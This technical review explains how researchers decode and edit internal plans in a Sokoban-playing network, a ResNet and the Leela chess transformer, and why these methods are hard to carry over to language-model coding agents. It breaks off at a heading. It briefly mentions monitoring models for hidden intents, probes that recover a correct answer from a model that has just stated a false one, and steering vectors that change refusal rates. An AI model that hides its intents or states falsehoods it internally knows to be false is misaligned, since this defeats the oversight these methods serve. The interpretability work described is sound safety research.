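# Obstacles to transferring plan-decoding methods from grid-world agents to transformer agents

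## Plans, probes and the two kinds of agent

In interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally, plan decoding is a technique researchers use to try to predict an AI agent's later actions from its internal computations and to show that those computations hold a plan. They have had good results with small networks that solve puzzles on a board, and would like to do the same for large language models that write code and operate computers, partly for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists detecting hidden intents among the tasks that most need a look inside the model. The puzzle-playing networks have several properties that make their plans easy to find, and language models lack most of them.

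### Two kinds of agent

An agent receives an observation, selects an action, and then receives a new observation that depends partly on that action. In the agents discussed here, a neural network selects the action. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers the network computes anew from each input. Because the weights are the same for every puzzle, any plan the network has for a particular puzzle must be in its activations.

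A grid-world agent is a small network that acts on a board of squares with a few possible moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), receives a seven-number code for each square, which marks the square as wall, box, target and so on. Each of its three layers keeps its own 8-by-8 grid of vectors (lists of numbers), with 32 numbers per square.

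The network is convolutional, so it runs the same small calculation at every square, using that square and its immediate neighbours. A side channel also spreads a summary of the whole board. The network is recurrent too, so each pass updates the existing grids, which carry over from one move to the next. The Sokoban agent makes three passes, or ticks, per move, then scores five options (the four directions and staying put) and takes the highest-scoring one.

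This design encourages spatial alignment, a fixed match between places in the network and places on the board. If the alignment holds, researchers can find what the network has computed about the square in row 3, column 5 by looking at the vector at the same position.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has a row of vectors where the DRC has a grid. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets a vector. Every layer then does two things. Attention computes, for each position, how much weight to give to other positions, and brings in a weighted mix of what they hold. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. Both steps add their output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at each layer is

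new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

and the running total at each position is the residual stream. In a language model, attention only looks backwards: a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens and never on later ones. The vector at the last position yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats.

A token position in a language model doesn't correspond to a fixed part of the world. The 212th token may be a file name in one run and a comma in the next. Because no token can draw on later ones, new text doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions. If a language model changes its plan, the change has to appear at new positions, whereas the Sokoban network overwrites the old plan with the revised one in the same 64 places.

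A language-model agent is a model of this sort run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The program around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the current folder and the request. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, here a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, which could be hundreds of calls later.

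A Sokoban move takes three ticks and ends in one of five outcomes, while a single tool call can take hundreds of tokens, each with its own pass through every layer. An agent with as few tools as Sokoban has moves can also have far more possible actions. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a minimal coding agent called Ark, whose whole loop takes 18 lines of code and whose model may choose among five actions: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. The "finish" action includes a patch, a block of text that specifies edits to the code, and there is no practical limit to how many different patches a model could write.

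The two agents also store memory differently. The Sokoban network's memory is a set of activations, while the language-model agent's memory is mostly text. As Valente points out, a language model retains nothing between requests, so the agent has to resend the relevant history each time. Codex also has a tool for writing down and updating a task plan. A decoder that recovers the plan from Codex's activations may therefore recover only what is already written in the prompt.

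### What counts as a plan

A plan here means a sequence of future actions, or of their effects, that a network represents before acting. The definition includes effects because a network might represent where the boxes will go without representing a list of moves.

Planning requires more than having a plan. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition is close to the one in classical AI, where planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. It is looser than the usual definition in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. There, planning means consulting an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action would bring about. The game-playing system MuZero has such a model and a hand-written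 search procedure. The Sokoban agent has neither, so Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way.

The word "somehow" lets the definition cover language models, which generally have no separate search module either. It also makes the condition about evaluation the hardest one to check. When a decoded plan starts down a blocked route and then switches to an open one, the network may have evaluated both routes, or it may have gradually improved a first guess without ever comparing alternatives.

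The condition about influence matters because a decoder can predict an agent's moves even when no plan guides them. In a corridor with no side doors, an agent's next ten moves are predictable from almost any data, even an image of the corridor, so a decoder could score perfectly on an agent that never looks beyond its next step. An agent might also compute a route that is encoded in its activations, but then act out of habit. Even perfect accuracy cannot rule out either case.

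### Probes

The basic tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property, called the concept label, from activations. For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork, and the relevant activation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Researchers record the activation over many runs, note which way the agent later turned, and fit a rule that predicts the turn from *a* and *b*.

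A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. For an activation (*a*, *b*), it might compute 2*a* − *b* and predict "left" if the result is positive and "right" if it is negative, so (3, 1) gives 5 and means left, while (1, 3) gives −1 and means right. Real linear probes use more numbers. For a label with five possible values and a vector of 32 numbers, the probe that Bush and colleagues use has five lists of 32 weights, 160 in total, and predicts the value with the largest sum.

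A weighted sum cannot represent every pattern. If the agent turned left exactly when *a* and *b* had the same sign, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would both mean left, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would both mean right, and no straight line would separate the left cases from the right cases. A non-linear probe, typically a small MLP, can learn this rule.

Researchers tend to try linear probes first, for two reasons. One is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that a weighted sum of the activations measures the concept and adding the direction to them strengthens it. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. The other reason is that a more powerful probe can compute the answer itself. If the activations encode the maze's layout, a big enough classifier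 can solve the maze from them, so its high score isn't evidence that the agent had solved it. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed one safeguard, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score from the real one. Accuracy of 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones would be only weak evidence that the agent had computed the answer.

Even if the probe passes, the network may not use the information the probe found. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes this as a disconnect between the probe and the original model. Among other reasons, the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, or the information may be left over from earlier processing, since whatever a transformer layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks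 can encode linguistic properties that their main task does not require. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer to a question from a model that had just given a false one.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe decodes and what drives a model's answer. They studied a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Google's open language model, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few recurring components, or features. Some features weighed heavily both in the probe and in the model's True-or-False answer. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, against 1% for random features, even though the probe's own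 output changed much more. The contrast was weaker on held-out statements, at about 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features do have some effect. But they are a poor guide to what drives the answer, and the probe's weights alone would not have shown this.

### Patching and steering

To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, researchers have to change the information and see what happens. Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run into another. Suppose the agent at the fork turns left with probability 0.95 in run A and turns right in run B. Researchers repeat run A, replace the activation with the one from run B, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability of turning left drops to 0.10, the patch has an effect of 0.85, and something in that activation matters to the choice.

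A change in behavior after copying an activation from one run into another doesn't settle what information caused the change, because the copied activation carries everything that differed between the runs. If the goal lay to the left in run A and to the right in run B, the patch may have transferred only the goal's location, not a plan. To address this, researchers can pick runs that share a goal but differ in the route, or copy only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. A patch with no effect is also ambiguous, since networks often hold the same information in several places.

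Steering adds a vector of the researcher's choosing:

steered activation = original activation + strength × steering vector

A common way to compute a steering vector is to average the activations in each of two sets of cases and subtract one average from the other. If the toy agent's activation averages (3, 1) before left turns and (1, 3) before right turns, the steering vector for "left" is (2, −2). Adding it at strength 1 to an activation of (1, 3) gives (3, 1), and the agent should now turn left. In language models, subtracting the average activation on prompts a model answers from the average on prompts it refuses gives a vector that can strongly change how often the model refuses. The weights of a linear probe can also serve as the steering vector, which is how Bush and colleagues edit the Sokoban agent's plans.

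Steering can provide evidence that a direction influences behaviour, which a probe cannot. But Barez and colleagues warn that a vector found on one task may fail on another, and that it may work through an unintended mechanism that has little to do with the concept it is supposed to represent. Steering strongly enough will also change behaviour by disrupting the network, so a careful experiment checks that the output still makes sense and that a random vector of the same size does not work just as well.

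### Four choices

Anyone building a plan decoder has to decide where in the agent to read, what to predict, what to score the prediction against, and how to test whether the agent uses the decoded information.

Reading a plan from a network's activations requires choosing a layer, a position and a moment. In the Sokoban network, the position takes almost no work to find. In a language model, the choice of moment alone can change the result. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where a language model moved through a grid written out as text. Activations from before the model's reasoning text held more information about the layout and the longer route, while those from after it held more about the next step.

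The choice of label matters just as much. Probes on the Sokoban network predict well what will happen on a given square, but they predict poorly which move the agent will make five steps from now. A researcher who had tried only the second label might have concluded that the network had no plan. When an agent has only four or five moves, a researcher can at least list the candidate labels. For a coding agent, the researcher has to choose whether to predict "edits a file", the name of the file, or the text of the edit.

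Scoring a plan decoder requires a reference plan, and the candidates can conflict. If the reference is a solver's optimal route, a decoder that faithfully reports an agent's bad plan gets a low score. If it is what the agent went on to do, the decoder is penalized whenever the agent sensibly dropped its plan after a surprise. Such surprises are rare on a fully visible board with fixed rules but routine for an agent that has to open a file to find out what is in it.

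Testing whether an agent uses a decoded plan requires a checkable prediction about its behaviour. In Sokoban, editing the plan should send the agent down a particular long corridor that it would otherwise avoid, and an observer can see whether it goes. If the decoded plan is "rewrite the parser, then run the tests", it is much less obvious what vector to add, where to add it, or which of the thousands of patches the model might then write would count as a success.

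## How a plan is read from a Sokoban-playing network

Sokoban is a good game for studying planning because its mistakes are permanent. The player can push a box but can't pull one, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the player loses the level. Even a push that puts one box on its target can block a corridor that another box needs.

Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It had no explicit world model or built-in search, yet it rivalled systems that had both. It also solved more levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few moves at the start. The benefit from extra time looked like planning, but a large stock of learned habits might have produced the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues tried to settle the question by looking inside the network. Their agent trained on 900,000 levels and solved 97.3% of levels it had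 not seen.

### Labels from the agent's own future

Before training a probe, a researcher has to guess what the plan consists of. In Sokoban, what happens to a square next depends only on the square and its surroundings, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would keep its plan in pieces, one per square. They chose two labels:

- **Agent approach direction:** the side from which the agent will next enter the square.
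- **Box push direction:** the direction in which a box will next leave the square.

Each label has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. "Never" means that the event will not happen again before the episode ends.

Suppose the agent, a box and its target are in row 4, at columns 1, 2 and 5 respectively. The agent steps right three times, pushing the box to the target. The box label is "right" for columns 2, 3 and 4, and "never" for column 5, where the box stops. The agent label for columns 2, 3 and 4 is "left", because the agent enters each of them from the left. After the first step, both labels for column 2 change to "never", unless the agent or another box will pass through it later.

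These labels depend on what happens later in the game, so the researchers added them after the agent had finished playing. They used the recording to mark each square at each step with what happened there next, without consulting a solver. If the agent mistakenly pushes a box into a corner, the correct labels trace the route into the corner, and a probe that predicts the winning route is scored lower. The probe therefore learns to predict what this particular agent will do, though matching the agent's behavior is only one possible standard for scoring a plan.

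Bush and colleagues also tried other labels. Labels for how the agent leaves a square, or how a box arrives on it, were somewhat harder to read with a one-square probe. Labels for whether the agent or a box would pass over the square, without the direction, were only slightly easier to read, which suggests that the network represents directions too.

The most obvious alternative label, the agent's action at each of the next ten steps, failed. For this label the probe received a whole layer and had 10,240 weights, yet it only slightly outperformed a probe that saw just the board. The researchers concluded that the network does not store its plan as an ordered list of moves. It stores something closer to a map with arrows showing which paths the agent will take, but often not which path comes first, so even someone with the whole map would struggle to name the seventh move.

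### One small probe for the whole board

The one-square probe has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A probe that also reads the eight surrounding squares takes 9 × 32 = 288 numbers as input and has 288 × 5 = 1,440 weights. Each probe applies the same weights to every square on the board. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer, using the activations after the third tick of each move. The training data came from 3,000 episodes, or about 106,600 moves. At 64 squares per move, that gives about 6.8 million labelled examples, so the one-square probe, with only 160 weights, can memorize little of the data.

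The researchers scored the probe with macro F1 because accuracy would be misleading. Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. For each class, F1 combines precision (how many of the squares marked "up" are "up") with recall (how many of the "up" squares the probe found). Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five classes. A probe that always predicts "never" gets zero on four of them, so it cannot score above 0.2.

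As a baseline, the researchers trained probes of the same two sizes on the raw board the network receives as input. The per-class scores they report for layer 3 have the following averages.

| Label | What the probe reads | One square | 3-by-3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | Layer 3 activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Box push direction | Raw board | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Agent approach direction | Layer 3 activations | 0.85 | 0.90 |
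| Agent approach direction | Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The difference between the two columns is the evidence for local storage. Including the neighbouring squares roughly doubles the score of a probe on the raw board, so those squares clearly contain useful information. Including them raises the score of a probe on the activations by only 0.05 to 0.07. If the network had spread its plan for a square over the surrounding vectors, the larger probe should have gained much more. Patches of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 squares also added little.

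Calling the storage "local" is still an approximation. At layer 3, the larger patch cuts the box probe's shortfall by about half, from 0.13 to 0.06, so some of the information is in neighboring squares. Storage appears more local at layer 2, where the one-square box probe already scores 0.93 and the larger patch adds about 0.01.

The raw-board baseline is also easy to beat. A one-square probe on the board receives only that square's contents, such as a wall or a box, while even a network without a plan would mix in information from other squares. The agent's training provides better evidence. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. The labels became readable over the same period that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Every copy had the same architecture, so the architecture alone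 cannot explain why the labels became readable.

### Watching the plan form

Because the network overwrites the same 64 places at every tick, researchers can apply a probe after each tick and watch the plan change. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks (three per move) while the board stayed the same. The macro F1 of the decoded plan rose over those ticks in all three layers. Since the labels come from the agent's later behaviour, the rise means that the decoded plan came closer to what the agent went on to do. The agent also solved more of the difficult levels after standing still, so the plans themselves were probably getting better too.

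To see how the plan grows, the researchers designed special levels and drew the box labels as arrows on the board at each tick. In some levels a chain of arrows grew from a box towards a target, and in others it grew backwards from a target until it reached a box. Often several chains grew at once, and some met in the middle. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it suits Sokoban well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start searching forwards and backwards.

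A few dozen hand-picked drawings can mislead, so an experiment with corridors is a useful check. Each level had a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. The tempting first move is to push the near box onto its target, but this blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If the network plans backwards from the far end, it should need more computation to detect the problem when the corridor is longer. As predicted, the agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any extra time, but needed three moves of standing still to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. In the decoded plans, a path grew back from the far end of the corridor, and the plan for the near box changed when the path reached the entrance.

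It is harder to show whether the network evaluates its plans. In several levels, the first plan sent a box down a short route that could not work, for instance because the agent could not get behind the box, and at later ticks the plan switched to a longer route that could. In others, the plan first assigned two boxes to one target and then reassigned one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan sometimes switched to the shortcut and sometimes stayed the same. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for alternatives.

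One test removed the agent from the board. The network still represented routes from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the plan later faded. A learned rule such as "in this position, step left" could not apply without an agent, so this result is evidence that the network uses a procedure for connecting boxes to targets wherever they are.

### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses the map of arrows, Bush and colleagues edited it. For each class *k*, the trained probe has a list of 32 weights, *w<sub>k</sub>*. The edit adds this list to the vector *g* at a chosen square (*x*, *y*):

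*g′<sub>x,y</sub>* = *g<sub>x,y</sub>* + *w<sub>k</sub>*

The probe's score for class *k* is the weighted sum *w<sub>k</sub>* · *g*, so the edit raises that score by *w<sub>k</sub>* · *w<sub>k</sub>*, which is always positive. Adding the vector for "never" to a square therefore makes the probe more likely to predict "never" there. The experiment tests whether the agent then avoids the square, which the change in the probe's score does not guarantee.

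The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 25 in which it could push one box to a target by a short route or a long one. Rotations and reflections turned each set into 200 levels. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. It also added the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the agent or the box had gone that way. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

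In this method, only the design of the levels, not the probes, depends on which route is better. The levels offer a shorter route because an agent that takes a longer one anyway has almost certainly responded to the edit.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
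| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same length as the real ones. For the agent's path at layer 3, their success rate was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets of vectors, so some sets must have worked quite often, possibly because any strong disturbance on the short path puts the agent off it. The rest of the data fits this explanation, since leaving out the "never" part of the edit reduced success much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The box result at layer 3, 80.6% against 4.1% for random vectors, is therefore cleaner evidence than the 98.8% result, even though its success rate is lower.

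The edits also changed the rest of the plan. In the examples that the researchers drew, one arrow on the first square of the long route was enough for the network to fill in the rest. In another 200 levels, built like the corridor levels, the agent failed every time without extra thinking time. Adding one or two arrows near the corridor's entrance let it solve many of them, much as extra thinking time did. Since the edits could repair a plan as well as spoil one, their effects are hard to explain as disruption alone.

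### Harder levels

These results come from levels that the researchers designed. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on a standard set of hard levels that an agent cannot solve by going for the nearest target. They trained their own DRC with three layers and three ticks, which received the board as a small colour image. Their box probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They excluded the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming.

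Steering was harder. Taufeeque and colleagues report that adding the class vector was not enough on these levels, so they raised the score of the wanted direction to a fixed value and set the scores of the other directions to zero. Editing the box label at a single square then changed the box's movement as intended in only 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without leading to an obvious dead end. For the agent label, the corresponding figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

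The success rates of 98.8% in Bush and colleagues' study and 7.1% in the 2024 study measure different things. Bush and colleagues intervened on every square of the short path, at every step, in levels where a good alternative was available. In the 2024 study, the researchers changed one square in an arbitrary position and left the neighbouring squares holding the old plan. They suspect that this mismatch contributed to the low success rate. They also found that the network usually returned to a better plan when they stopped editing. Changing one square is therefore an unreliable way to steer an agent whose plan is spread over many squares.

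In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for signs that the network searches, meaning that it generates several plans, gives each a value and picks the best. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the thinking time a level required did not track the work a standard search algorithm did on it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

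The agent sometimes walks in a circle before making an irreversible move, and the decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The agent seems to have learned to circle to give itself more time to plan. A decoder that reads the network during a circle may therefore find a plan that the agent is about to replace.

### Reading the plan without a probe

In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same network one channel at a time, without probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers at each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand and could read many of them directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will go right.

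The researchers classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which hold the routes of boxes, of the agent, or of several directions combined. To check the classification, they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, while leaving them able to respond to the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The reduction was 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels, so the difference is not due simply to there being more path channels.

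Some path channels hold near-term moves and others hold later ones. This lets the network represent two boxes crossing the same square at different times in different directions, which a single arrow per square cannot do. The long-term channel holds the later box's direction until the earlier box has passed, and the value then moves to the short-term channel. A probe for the next box to leave the square does not detect the later box.

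Editing the channels also steered the agent more reliably than using the probes. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% for the 2024 box probe, and editing the agent channels worked in 53.2%, against 20.7% for the agent probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Even in a network this small, a probe that predicts well can point in a partly wrong direction.

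Once they knew which channels held the plan, the researchers could study the weights that connect them. The small grids of weights that the network applies at every square, called kernels, turned out to contain most of the planning procedure:

1. Kernels that respond to the board image switch on a few squares of path next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each path by copying it to the next square. In a "right" channel, one kernel extends the path to the right, away from a box, and another extends it to the left, back from a target. Weaker kernels pass the path to a channel for a different direction, which produces a turn. Because they are weaker, the network turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
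3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stop the path from growing through them.
4. The extension kernels carry negative values as readily as positive ones, so a dead end spreads back along the path and erases it. Another route can then take over.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The second step confirms at the level of weights that the plan grows from both ends, as the drawings of arrows had suggested. The researchers tested the last step by deleting the kernels through which two directions suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, the intact network settled on one within a couple of moves, while the altered network kept both.

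This also partly answers whether the network evaluates its plans or only improves a first guess. The network can represent two candidate routes at once and reject one because it hits a wall or because the other has stronger activation. This is an unusual way of comparing alternatives, because the network does not appear to calculate that a nine-square route is worse than a six-square one. The shorter route tends to be chosen because it connects the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also got the network, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards including the outer walls, to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4, which kept long paths from fading.

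The explanation is partial because 21 of the 96 channels are still unlabeled. But the researchers found the same kinds of kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the procedure is not specific to one training run.

### Other networks and another game

The DRC could be a special case, since its design strongly favors this kind of plan. Bush and colleagues therefore ran preliminary tests on a ResNet, a more ordinary network that passes the board through 24 blocks in sequence and has no memory between moves. Each block adds its output to its input, as the layers of a transformer do.

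Probes could read the same two labels at single squares. The box label became clearer until about the tenth block and the agent label until about the sixteenth, as if the network first computed where the boxes should go and then how the agent should walk there. Steering also worked, although the researchers had to multiply the probe's vectors by four. It was very successful at the first block, even though the probes were less accurate there than at later blocks, so the best block for reading a plan may not be the best one for changing it.

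The ResNet result shows that the method doesn't depend on recurrence. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work on transformers in general, because this ResNet also kept an 8-by-8 grid with 32 numbers per square from the first block to the last.

The researchers also tested the same type of network in a different game, Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts chase it. The network again had one vector per square, but probes for the agent approach direction found little evidence of it. After some experimentation, the researchers got better results with a version that covered only the next 16 steps. A one-square probe could then read which squares the agent would visit. Reading the direction as well took a 3-by-3 patch, so either the network spreads that information over neighbouring squares or the larger probe was computing the direction itself.

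Bush and colleagues suspect that even the 16-step label only correlates with what the network represents. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, however far away it was, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. They report no steering experiments for this game. A label that had worked well in Sokoban failed when the game changed, even though the network's design stayed the same.

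### Finding the labels from scratch

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, provide some evidence on how much the method's success depends on someone guessing the right label, although they gathered it for a different purpose. They gave teams of AI agents the Sokoban environment, a trained DRC and the question of whether such a network forms internal plans. The agents had no access to the web or to the original paper. Du and Chung divided that paper's findings into 11 items and counted how many each team found and supported with experiments.

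Their own system, Station, recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 items over three runs. It uses six agents built on different language models, which pursue their own lines of research and read each other's results. Station found almost all of the items about probing and about 60% of those about how plans form and how to edit them, but it did not find that the network plans from both ends. The other systems, OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 and three versions of a program called AI Scientist-v2, recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the items. Their records suggest that these systems chose unsuitable things to probe for early on, which held back all their later work.

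One reason for caution is that Chung also co-wrote the original Sokoban study. Another is that some of the language models may have seen its findings in training, since the study appeared in April 2025 and the models' knowledge cutoffs are as late as January 2026. Du and Chung reply that the weaker systems could have seen the findings too, and that recalled findings received no credit without a supporting experiment. For plan decoding, the failures are more informative than the successes. The network demonstrably contained a plan, and the board was small enough to print on a page, yet a poor first choice of label still hid most of the plan from these systems.

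### What each step takes from the setting

Reading the plan relies on the network having one vector per square, in the same place at every step and in every layer. The researcher therefore knows where to look, and all 64 squares can share one probe, so 160 weights suffice and there are millions of examples. Bush and colleagues point out that other agents, such as those that control simulated robot bodies with plain MLPs, are unlikely to have this layout. A researcher would then have to probe a whole layer at once. Bush and colleagues also assume that the network represents the labels linearly, and say that non-linear probes would be needed if it does not.

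Labelling relies on Sokoban's rules. A square has four sides, so five classes (one per side, plus "never") cover everything that can happen there. The board is fixed, so "this square" refers to the same place throughout an episode. Episodes last at most 120 steps, so "never" has a definite meaning and the researcher can soon check it. Nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so a plan made early can still describe what happens 50 steps later. This last property doesn't hold in Mini PacMan, where the original label failed.

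The raw board has the same layout as the network's activations, so researchers can check the probe by training an identical one on the board. Comparing the two shows how much information the network has added.

Watching the plan form requires a network that can keep computing while the environment stays unchanged. In the DRC, extra ticks revise the plan in place, so the researcher can compare the same square from one tick to the next. In the ResNet, the researcher can make a similar comparison between blocks, but only within a single move. To recognize that a plan grows from both ends, the researcher also has to know where the ends are. In Sokoban, these are the boxes and targets, which are visible on the board.

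Editing has the most requirements. It needs a vector for each class, which comes from the linear probe, and a grid square to add the vector to. It also needs levels with exactly two sensible routes, one known to be better, which researchers could build because they controlled the whole environment. Finally, it needs an outcome that anyone can verify by checking which squares the agent or the box crossed.

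**Explaining the procedure** from the weights depends on the network's basic operation happening to match the game's moves. A kernel can shift a pattern one square to the right, which is also what a push to the right does to a box. The network could therefore build a working model of the game's moves from the operation its architecture already performed at every square.

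## Transformers that play board games

A language model differs from the Sokoban network in both its architecture and how it receives information about its surroundings. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, helps to separate these two differences. Its network is a transformer, but it has one position for each of the 64 squares, so it keeps the spatial alignment.

In normal play, the engine combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network's output to choose which to follow. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied only the policy network, without search. This network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it takes one position and outputs a probability for every legal move. It runs once per move with no memory of earlier moves, so any look-ahead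 must happen within its 15 layers. Even without search, it is far stronger than most amateurs.

Attention in Leela is bidirectional, so each square's vector can draw on every other square's. At the end, the network scores a move using only the vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

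### Picking positions that need look-ahead

To test the guess, Jenner and colleagues needed positions where they already knew which future moves to look for. The chess website Lichess publishes puzzles with one winning first move and a principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

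They started with 900,000 puzzles. To remove those that a shallow rule could solve, they discarded any puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move would be hard to predict if the second were uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

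This selection favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects Jenner and colleagues found are generally much weaker in the other 17%.

### From the third move back to the first

For the patching experiment, the researchers made a corrupted copy of each board by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They chose changes that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that they would matter mainly to a network that looks ahead. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its vectors with those from the corrupted run, one square and one layer at a time.

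They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the square that differed between the two boards. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. In the puzzle with the knight and the rook, h4 matters most in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones.

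Something must therefore carry information from h4 to g6. Each layer of Leela has 24 attention heads, which are parallel attention calculations with their own weights. In 29.8% of puzzles, the strongest of the 4,096 links between squares in one layer 12 head was the one that brings information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting that link's weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

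Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. The researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square, which should hide what that piece could do from there. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5.

Their probe copies the form of the layer-12 head. For each square *y*, it computes

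score(*y*) = (*U h<sub>y</sub>*) · (*V h*<sub>first</sub>) + *c*

where *h<sub>y</sub>* is the vector at *y*, *h*<sub>first</sub> is the vector at the first move's target, *U* and *V* are learned matrices that shrink 768 numbers to 32, and *c* is a constant. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third move. After layer 12 the probe was right 92% of the time, against 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

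The probe has about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 for the one-square Sokoban probe, because it reads a relation between two squares. It still uses the same weights for every square, as the Sokoban probe does, so it relies on the same alignment between network and board.

The probe could easily beat an untrained-network baseline even if the trained network only marked the squares where a check was possible. The patching and attention-head results are therefore stronger evidence of look-ahead, because they link the third move's square to the choice of the first move.

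### Longer lines and rival lines

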